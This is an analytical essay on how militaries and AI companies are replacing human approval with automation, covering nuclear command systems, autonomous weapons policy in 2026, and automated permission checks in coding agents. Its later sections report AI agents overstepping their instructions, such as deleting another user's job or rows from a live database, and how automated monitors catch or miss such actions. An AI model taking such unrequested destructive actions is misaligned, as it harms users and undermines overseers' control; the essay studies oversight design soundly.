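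The Soviet leadership had a similar problem with VRYAN, a computer program that compared Soviet and American strength to warn if the United States was close to decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched their leaders' suspicions. The program turned those suspicions into numbers, which reinforced them. People made all the decisions, but they mistook their own fears for independent evidence.

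### Perimeter

The Soviet Union went further towards automation with Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "dead hand". It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. Horowitz and colleagues base their description on interviews with former Soviet officers, whose accounts differ.

Leaders would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. A network of sensors would monitor Soviet territory for the light, radiation, tremors and pressure of nuclear explosions. If it detected any, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the military's General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, Perimeter would give duty officers in an underground bunker the authority to launch. They could fire rockets that would broadcast launch codes to the missile silos as they flew across the country.

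On this account, people made the final decision even here. Some former officials said that the Soviet Union had studied or developed such a system but never put it into service. Several others said it was active but didn't make clear how much of it was automatic. Outsiders therefore can't be certain that a person was always in the loop.

The Soviet Union didn't tell the Americans about Perimeter, so the system could hardly deter them. Former officers explained that it was meant to influence Soviet leaders. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning may feel that he must launch his missiles before they are destroyed. If he trusts that retaliation will follow even after his death, he can wait to see whether the warning is real. In the inequality, Perimeter reduced *W*, the loss from waiting.

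The drawback was that the final human check was weaker. The system would skip the normal chain of command and leave the decision to a few officers underground, who had just learned of nuclear explosions and could not reach their superiors. They could refuse, as Petrov in effect did, but they would have had far less reason to think the alarm was false.

### A promise that is hard to check

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed, in the words of the White House, the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, not a treaty, so a later government can abandon it without formally withdrawing. It included no inspections and no definition of human control.

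The statement also leaves open much of what this section describes. Perimeter, as the former officers described it, would probably have complied, since a duty officer had to act before any missile flew. A president who had two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation would probably comply too. Even a strict promise would be hard to verify. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation resides in software, so a country would struggle to prove that it had automated its retaliation. It would have the same difficulty proving that it hadn't.

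Still, a promise of this sort is easier to keep when both countries trust their ability to retaliate, because neither would give up much by keeping a person in the decision or gain much by cheating.

### Faster machines, shorter crises

Accidental escalation could begin without nuclear weapons. Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed drones and automatic defences. A drone from one side malfunctions and turns towards the other side's ship. The ship's defences shoot it down and fire at the vessel that launched it, and that vessel's defences fire back. Both ships' defences have followed their instructions. By the time the two governments learn about it a few seconds later, sailors are dead and each side has evidence that the other attacked.

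Paul Scharre, one of Horowitz's co-authors, calls this a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer made a similar argument in 2017 about autonomous weapons that watch each other at close range. Horowitz and colleagues explain the danger using the concept of tight coupling, from the study of industrial accidents. In a tightly coupled system, one event causes the next with little time for anyone to step in. Automation can tighten the coupling and speed up events. No side can thoroughly test how its software will behave against an enemy's, because the enemy keeps its software secret.

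The prospect of such fighting could also make people hasty. A government that expects its rival to win within an hour has a reason to act first. This adds to the pressure to delegate that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

This argument is mostly theoretical. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, although false alarms and accidents have raised tensions many times. The USS Vincennes killed hundreds of Iranian civilians during a sea battle, but the United States and Iran did not go to full-scale war. Both sides had days to consider their responses. An automatic exchange of fire would remove some of that time at the start, but governments could still stop after the first few minutes, unless the losses had made stopping politically impossible or the fighting had damaged nuclear forces.

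Automation can also give leaders more time. Suppose a president has ten minutes before it is too late to launch, and the missile crews need four of them to enter targets and prepare, leaving six to decide. If computers cut the preparation to ten seconds, the president has almost ten minutes to decide. Both Russia and the United States could reportedly retarget their missiles in about ten seconds, which probably made it easier for them to agree after the Cold War to stop aiming at each other in peacetime. Earlier detection has the same effect. Crowe said the long range of the Aegis radar normally gave a crew more time to think, but the Vincennes was too close to the airfield to benefit.

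Whether people keep the time that automation saves depends on which step it replaces. Faster detection and preparation leave more time for the decision in between. But removing steps also removes chances to notice a mistake. Horowitz and colleagues mention that Russian missiles reportedly returned to their wartime targets automatically if launched without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could have struck an American city.

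### Why Phalanx fires and presidents decide

Defensive use explains only part of the difference between the systems. Phalanx fires only when something is approaching the ship, so rivals who don't attack have little to fear from it and can tolerate it more easily. But nuclear retaliation is also defensive in that sense, and the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery both believed they were defending themselves.

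How narrowly the target is defined matters more. Very few harmless objects fly at a warship just above the waves at the speed of sound, so a gun that fires at anything that does will rarely hit the wrong target. Patriot did well against ballistic missiles, which follow a distinctive path, but failed when its criteria were broad enough to include a jet coming in to land. The signs of a nuclear attack are even harder to define, because a country preparing to strike first can look much like one that fears being struck.

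After a mistaken shot, a Patriot crew can change the battery's mode, and the Army can change its software before the next war. A mistaken nuclear launch might leave nobody to learn from it. A mistaken shot from an air defence system can kill two people or 290, while a nuclear launch could kill many millions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each alarm has a one in 100,000 chance of leading an automatic system to start a war that kills 100 million people. A person who caught only half of those mistakes would save an average of 500 lives per alarm, which would justify a good deal of delay.

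Requiring human approval makes sense only while the delay is tolerable. With Phalanx, delay means losing the ship. For a nuclear power, it has usually meant retaliating later, with forces the enemy couldn't find. Horowitz and colleagues warn that AI could help to locate mobile missiles and submarines, although finding them all at once would be very difficult. A state that believed its rival could find them all at once would have to reconsider how long its leaders could safely wait.

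## Are armed forces now removing human approval from targeting?

Missile defence crews let their weapons fire without waiting for approval because they have only seconds to respond. In most attacks, the attacker chooses when to strike, so commanders have often had hours or days to approve a target. In 2026 the United States began preparing for faster decisions by rewriting its targeting doctrine, ordering an update of its main policy on autonomous weapons, and announcing a command for autonomous warfare. American officials maintain that a person still makes every decision to strike. That may be true, but an account from Gaza suggests that the person approving a strike can spend as little as 20 seconds on the decision. In Ukraine, a Russian drone reportedly chose its own target.

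### From approval to monitoring

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how the US armed forces decide what to attack. The military approved a new version in April 2026 without announcing it. It isn't classified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg News reviewed the new version and described it that June in a report that NDTV republished.

A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts that the military will move from "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, to "on the loop" systems, in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

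American planners evidently take the argument from competition seriously. They could still be wrong about what their adversaries will do, and their prediction could be partly self-fulfilling. A Chinese or Russian planner who reads Bloomberg's report can cite American advances as a reason to automate, just as American planners cite Chinese and Russian advances.

The doctrine also warns that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any. It tells the military to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. None of the cautions that Bloomberg quoted requires a person to approve each strike.

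A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the chapter concerns the future. The statement can't cover every automated weapon, because Phalanx and similar defences already fire without approval of each shot. Its meaning also depends on which decisions count as critical. If an officer approves an attack on a port and software picks the cranes to hit, the Pentagon could say that a person made the critical decision.

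On the day of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for targeting and battle management. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the network would give commanders better information faster and keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. Faster preparation could leave more time for that judgement. But the doctrine predicts that AI will "increase the tempo of operations", and if staff use the saved time to process more targets, they may have less time to think about each one.

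Monitoring also requires staff. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon division that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

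### The directive that was due in September

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has not required a person in the loop for every weapon. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which replaced one from 2012, requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in the words of the Department of Defense's announcement. For some weapons, the appropriate level could be a decision to switch them on.

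The stronger safeguard is that senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. Outsiders can't judge how strict these reviews are, because the department has said little about which weapons go through them, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a review every year. The new text has to respect the chain of command and fit a policy of adopting AI faster. The memorandum commits to "controllable" AI, defined as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop could satisfy that definition. The phrase "human oversight" appears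 in the memorandum only once, in an accusation that America's competitors neglect it.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was long enough to study the risks, including that autonomous weapons would fire on American troops. He also pointed out that an accident could cost the United States its access to foreign bases and airspace, which gives an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating a system the military has fielded in haste. This is a useful objection to the argument from speed, because a slower rival could gain from a faster one's hurry. Other Democrats in Congress feared that the administration wanted to weaken human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

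No reissued directive had come to light by early December 2026, so nobody outside the government can say what changed, if anything did. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security, and *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from the week of the deadline, treated it as unfinished. The Pentagon could have issued the new directive quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine, although it cleared the 2023 directive for public release. The memorandum also provided for a classified annex.

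A new text might have to cover software as well as weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Otherwise a program could choose every target in a campaign and avoid scrutiny under the directive because pilots drop the bombs.

Congress may also write part of the policy into law. A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A later defence secretary could not rewrite a law on his own, as he could a directive. But a commander can be responsible for a strike he did not approve. Leaders of the House and Senate committees were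 still negotiating the final bill in late November, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported.

### Project Agincourt

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, along with Project Agincourt, the team that will set it up. The command still didn't exist in early December. A 30 November memo gave the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to send the president its choice of commander (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is due to reach its first working stage by 1 October 2027.

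Reports differ on whether Congress has to approve the new command. Vincent wrote that a command of this kind needs authorisation in law. According to the National Law Review, the president can create one under existing law and then notify Congress. It added that the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

The plans for the autonomous warfare command describe a smaller change in human control than its name suggests. The command is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). In MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth says the lesson from Ukraine is that the military needs a system built to adapt. The November memo likewise focuses on large quantities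 of cheap unmanned equipment. An operator can still approve every shot a drone takes, so buying more drones is not evidence that the military is dropping human approval.

The project's way of choosing weapons could still affect human approval. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reported that the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat would determine "which systems scale, and which are cut". Such testing would spread whichever approach the scoring rewards. In an exercise, for example, one drone might wait for approval and hit six correct targets an hour, while another fires by itself and hits ten targets, one of them a school bus. The second drone wins nine to six if the judges count only correct hits, but loses badly if they deduct twenty points for the bus.

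### A thousand targets in a day

The United States struck a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran and more than 3,000 by the end of the week, according to *The cost of hollowing out human accountability*, an opinion piece in Fast Company. The piece cites Hegseth's statement that the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003 hit half as many.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer to consider each one. Planners can prepare a list of fixed targets long before a war, and many people can review it at once. If each target took one person two hours, 250 people could review a thousand in one eight-hour shift, and the United States military could assign that many. The pressure to decide quickly is greater when a target appears during the fighting, such as a moving missile launcher, and the totals don't show how many targets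 were of this kind.

Fast Company credits AI with making this pace possible. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, acknowledged using AI to help people make "smarter decisions faster" but said humans remained in the loop for every targeting decision. Both claims could be true, but neither comes with enough detail to check. To judge how carefully people approved targets, outsiders would need to know how many targets the software proposed, how long people spent reviewing each one and how often they rejected one.

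The Pentagon is investigating a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg did not mention AI playing a role in the strike. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI might help with targeting mistakes, for example by automatically comparing a target with public sources such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. This check might add only a few seconds, and any anomaly it found would give the person who approves the strike a better reason to refuse it.

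Israel's war against Hamas provides more direct evidence about how long human approval takes. The Israeli military used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. An operator quoted in a press investigation reported spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to the operator, people came to trust the system and eventually checked only that the target was male. Israel's official position is that every targeting decision included human assessment. One operator's account can't establish what happened across the whole army, but the two accounts could both be true, because checking only that a target is male is still a very minimal form of human assessment.

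One person can approve 180 targets an hour at 20 seconds each, compared with six at ten minutes each. The 20-second check would catch a case in which Lavender had selected a woman by mistake, but it would miss the most important error, marking a male civilian as a militant. In terms of the break-even rule, the operator's chance of catching that error was close to zero, so the approval step added delay and almost no protection.

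Competition for speed doesn't explain the short checks very well. Hamas was not known to have a similar system that could choose targets faster, and the operator attributed the short checks to trust in the software and the time it saved. An army with a long list of suspects can want to get through it quickly whether or not its enemy is getting faster, and human approval may become a formality even though the rules still require it.

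### Jamming in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine are adding autonomy to small attack drones, and the usual explanation is jamming. A pilot steers these drones by radio, using video from an onboard camera. The link often fails near the target because the drone is flying low and enemy jammers are close. With terminal autonomy, the pilot selects a target on the screen and software steers the drone for the last stretch. A drone that flies at 30 metres a second and loses its link 600 metres from the target flies for its last 20 seconds without human control. The pilot has approved the target but can't call off the attack if a child walks up to the target during that time.

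The pressure from jamming differs from the pressure for speed, because a pilot whose radio is jammed can't approve a strike at all. A clearer screen or a second pilot might speed up a decision but wouldn't restore the radio link. Both sides have also used drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, so the pilot stays in control until impact. Armed forces would have little use for such a cable if they were giving up control mainly because pilots react too slowly.

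The war in Ukraine therefore gives limited support to the claim that militaries remove humans from the loop for speed. It does support the broader claim that competition pushes them to do so, since one side can force the other to choose between human control and a working weapon. Terminal autonomy also makes it easier to build weapons that find their own targets, because a computer that can keep a chosen lorry in view may need only different software to find one itself.

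Russia may have begun removing human approval from targeting. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. People had directed the drone to the station, but its onboard software then chose what to hit there, probably the propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators drew this conclusion from the wreckage, which contained an Nvidia computer and software that appeared to recognise targets by sight. The wreckage is better evidence of the drone's capabilities than of how it chose its target in this strike, and some of the people who examined it were on Ukraine's side in the war.

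If the account is right, the Russians chose the place in advance and let the drone choose what to hit there. Jamming or a shortage of pilots would explain this better than a need for speed, since propane tanks don't move and a human would have had time to decide.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, supplied tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in its operations against Iran. Anthropic and the Pentagon then fell out over fully autonomous weapons. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic insisted AI wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. C4ISRNET reported that an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company by the beginning of October 2026.

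The government's position is clearest in the White House memorandum of June, which names no company but directs agencies to make sure that no supplier can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. A serious argument for this is that a company that can restrict a model during a war has a veto over military operations, and voters can't remove its executives. Most governments would replace a missile manufacturer if its missiles stopped working because it disapproved of the target.

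On the other hand, a company that builds a model may know about weaknesses its customers haven't discovered. If it sells the model for a purpose it considers unsafe, soldiers and civilians bear most of the risk. Government policy is also a weak substitute for contractual limits if officials can change it without telling the public, as they did with the targeting doctrine in April.

The dispute is partly about the future. If a person is in the loop for every critical decision, Anthropic's condition would have had little effect on the military in 2026. It would restrict the military more if it adopted the "completely autonomous systems" predicted in its doctrine, and the Pentagon wants to keep that choice for itself. Anthropic's objection might also weaken if models become more reliable, but greater reliability wouldn't address the claim that a person should make the final decision to kill.

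One supplier's refusal can have only a limited effect. The memorandum also tells agencies to buy advanced models from several companies, so the military can probably get similar technology from Anthropic's rivals if they accept the Pentagon's terms. Blacklisting a company that imposes limits also shows the others what could happen if they refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction that the systems under the fewest constraints will spread most seems to apply here, although the selection is made by a customer who could choose differently.

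### Command instead of control

Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask for human control over each action. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) criticise the popular principle of "meaningful human control", under which people must keep real control over the use of force. They argue that this principle assumes machines have little autonomy and commanders manage every detail. They expect the human role to move from control to command as robots become more capable.

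Hepworth and colleagues use mission command as their model. It developed from Prussian army practice and is now NATO's official command philosophy. A leader explains an operation's purpose, the intended result and the acceptable risks, then lets subordinates decide how to achieve that result. For example, a captain ordered to hold a bridge until noon doesn't need headquarters to approve each shot. Hepworth and colleagues follow Australian doctrine, which separates command, including responsibility and accountability, from control over how subordinates carry out orders.

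Suppose the captain has fifty armed drones instead of fifty soldiers. She could set them to attack only military vehicles within two kilometres of the bridge, never fire towards the village, stop after ten attacks, and return if they lose contact for five minutes. She can think through these pre-set limits before the fighting starts, and the drones can then act at full speed. Commanders have also long authorised attacks without seeing every target, as when they order artillery to shell a trench.

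The comparison with human subordinates has weaknesses. Mission command depends on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines can meet several of its principles only in some contexts. A good lieutenant knows why the captain wants the bridge and will notice if holding it has become pointless. A lieutenant can also refuse an unlawful order and be tried for an unlawful act, whereas a drone can't stand trial. If the drones attack an ambulance that their software misclassified as a military vehicle, the captain may have followed every rule of good command, and it could be hard to say who is to blame.

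Limits also go out of date. In Just Security's example, tanks scatter before a drone swarm arrives, so an approved target can quickly become something the commander never considered. Monitoring could help if someone has the time and the radio link to intervene, but the case for command is strongest where those are missing. The cap of ten attacks would at least bound the harm from a bad limit, as a cap on Knight Capital's positions would have bounded its losses.

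Some opponents would reject even well-designed limits. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and wants a ban. On that view, a person has to decide to kill another person, and a commander who approves a category of targets has not made that decision. This objection doesn't depend on how often the machines make mistakes. But those who hold it have to explain why artillery is acceptable, since gunners often can't see whom they will kill. They could answer that gunners at least choose where each shell lands, while a drone that searches for its own targets may kill someone at a place and time that nobody chose.

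## Are companies removing human approval from AI agents?

Software companies have gone further than armed forces in letting machines approve decisions, at least small ones. During 2026, Anthropic replaced most approval prompts in its coding agent with an automated check, and OpenAI offered a similar check in its own. Coding is where people have the most experience with agents. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of agent actions on the company's public API.

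### From prompts to an automated check

Claude Code is an agent that edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. A single command can delete a folder or publish a private document. By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before every command and file change, so the programmer couldn't start a large task and walk away.

Users could avoid the approval prompts in two ways. They could run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it could do little damage, but they had to reconfigure the sandbox for each new tool. Or they could choose a setting Anthropic named "dangerously skip permissions", which skipped all the prompts.

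Anthropic introduced a third option, auto mode, on 24 March 2026, according to a company post quoted by SQ Magazine. In auto mode, a second AI model decides whether an action goes ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the mode as a research preview for Team plan customers.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project, because the programmer can review and undo those edits. Most other actions, including commands, go to the automated check. A fast first stage allows or blocks the action, and errs towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a slower second stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision. If the second stage also blocks it, the agent has to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session,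 the agent stops and asks the user.

The check compares each action with what the user asked for. In an example based on Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name. Auto mode is meant to block this because the job could belong to somebody else.

In early tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It let through about nine (17 per cent) of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic said this was a large improvement for people who skipped all the prompts, but "arguably a regression" for people who approved every action carefully.

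Five months after the preview, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans from 14 August. Users could switch back, and anyone who had already set a different default kept it. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. On 22 October, the company added that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, extending it well beyond programming.

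Many users had already stopped approving commands one by one. By June, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off altogether. Auto mode added a check for these users because it suspends the broadest rules while it is on.

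### A planted command

Anthropic compared the automated check with people before changing the default. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

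The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

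People blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same.

The trial has several weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own code, and a programmer whose customers' records were at risk might read more carefully. A clearly dangerous command is also easier to recognise than a plausible one that goes slightly beyond the user's instructions. The results also cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how often the testers refused safe ones.

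Even if working on their own code made people three times as good at spotting danger, they would catch about 41 per cent, less than half of what the automated check caught. Simon Willison, an independent programmer, commented on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepted that automated checking was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that the check had missed 11 per cent and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

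Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

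But users chose which mode to work in. If they switch to manual approval for their most dangerous work, those sessions will contain more serious harm even if approval prevents some of it. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer, says he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session touches the company's live infrastructure.

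Anthropic also found that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. This suggests that people contribute more when reviewing plans than when approving individual commands. The rates don't measure how well people catch danger, since most commands are harmless and users may reject a safe plan because they want something else.

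### One person, two catch rates

Under the break-even rule, the value of a person's approval depends partly on *q*, the share of harmful actions the person catches. Anthropic's trial gives two very different values of *q* for the same people.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that a dangerous command costs £5,000 if it runs. A programmer paid £60 an hour spends six seconds checking each command, which costs 10p. If she is the only safeguard and catches 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, her checks save an average of 68p per command. She should keep checking, even though she misses most of the dangerous commands, because the checks save more than they cost.

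If the automated check runs before she reviews a command, it catches 89 per cent by itself, which is worth £4.45 a command. She adds only the six commands in 1,053 that she would catch and the check would miss, or about 0.6 per cent. Her approval is then worth just under 3p a command, which is less than six seconds of her time costs. She is as accurate as before, but the check has already caught most of what she would have caught.

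With these numbers, human approval on its own saves money when a dangerous command would cost more than about £740. When added after the check, it saves money only above about £17,000. For a command that could destroy a £1 million database, even a catch rate of 0.6 per cent is worth more than £5 each time. This fits Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to live systems.

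The two safeguards also tended to miss the same commands. At their usual rate of 13.6 per cent, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they stopped six. A firm therefore can't assume that a second safeguard will catch its usual share of what the first one missed.

However, the 0.6 per cent figure comes from people who were approving one prompt after another. A programmer who had to approve only three unusual commands a week would probably read them more carefully. Human review is therefore most useful as a backup to the check when it is rarely required, and a company that kept all the old prompts as an extra precaution would benefit least from it.

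### Speed, fatigue or safety?

Anthropic has given speed, approval fatigue and safety as reasons for auto mode. In March it emphasised long tasks that could run without interruption and also cited approval fatigue. At that point it claimed only that auto mode was safer than skipping the prompts. In August it claimed that auto mode was safer than typical human approval. Speed and fatigue therefore better explain why Anthropic built the feature, though safety can help explain why it changed the default.

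In the break-even rule, fatigue lowers *q*, and more is lost by waiting when agents are faster. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, calls human oversight "the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. She reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). However, the keenest adopters may have been more productive anyway.

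Much of the pressure came from within the product. Users who found the approval prompts too slow could turn them off with a setting in Claude Code instead of buying a competitor's agent. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated the prompts, but the company considered skipping them altogether too dangerous to allow. Before auto mode existed, one engineer there started building his own replacement, which automatically approved the routine 90 per cent of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

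Users also give up approving actions as they gain experience. Anthropic found in February that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people who had reached 750. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns instead of 5. They were moving from approving actions (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop), with no rival forcing them to. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean they were watching more closely for danger.

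OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival in coding agents, made a similar change to its agent, Codex, at nearly the same time. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the feature, which OpenAI released in late April. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, and when it needs to do something outside, a separate agent approves or refuses the request. In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three.

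Trębacz and colleagues give much the same reasons as Anthropic. Users were turning off restrictions, writing overly permissive rules, or approving commands they didn't understand, and they lost time when agents stopped every few minutes. OpenAI's documentation describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That is fair because the settings that limit what the agent can reach stay the same, but software decides whether to make exceptions to them.

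These events are consistent with competition but don't prove it. Neither company cites the other's product as a reason, though companies seldom would. Both had models that could work for longer and users with the same complaints, so they might have arrived at the same feature independently. Their rollouts have also differed. OpenAI's documentation describes automatic review as something the user turns on. Zac Hall, an editor at the technology site 9to5Mac, noted that OpenAI at one point kept its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 out of the automatic mode as a precaution.

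Some customers have kept approval for particular actions. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when Claude Code reviews a colleague's work for him, he reads each review before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve e-mails or other messages to people. An embarrassing e-mail is harder to undo than a wrong edit to a file, and an e-mail can usually wait for approval.

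### The queue moves to code review

A programmer who no longer approves each command may still approve the result. Programmers normally submit their work as a pull request, which a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the shared program. One such review can cover hundreds of an agent's actions, provided someone has time to read the pull request. Adobe and Nuro use auto mode this way, so engineers receive finished pull requests instead of approval prompts.

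*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a business software company where time for human review ran short. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, so the researchers treat its gains as an upper bound for a typical firm.

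The developers started using AI at different times, which allowed a before-and-after comparison for each one. Colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months served as a control, so a busy month for the whole company wouldn't count as an effect of AI. Output had been flat before developers started, which supports the comparison. But the developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, and the most enthusiastic might have changed their habits in other ways at the same time.

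Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase to AI. In their main estimate, AI multiplied each developer's output by 1.46, with an initial jump of about 12 per cent and further gains as use accumulated. Two other statistical methods gave smaller average effects, one of them too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

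The number of people reviewing code grew more slowly than the amount of code. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
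| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests approved without a comment stayed at about half. As the number of pull requests grew, the typical reviewer gave about twice as many of these silent approvals a month, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. A silent approval may be sound, because good code often needs no comment, but an approval given without a real review would look the same in the records.

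The percentages understate the change because volume also grew. Out of every 100 pull requests before the increase, about 11 had no human reviewer. If volume then grew 3.1 times, about 99 out of 310 would have had none, a ninefold increase. The number with written comments from a person would have risen from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more reviewing in total but couldn't keep up with the volume.

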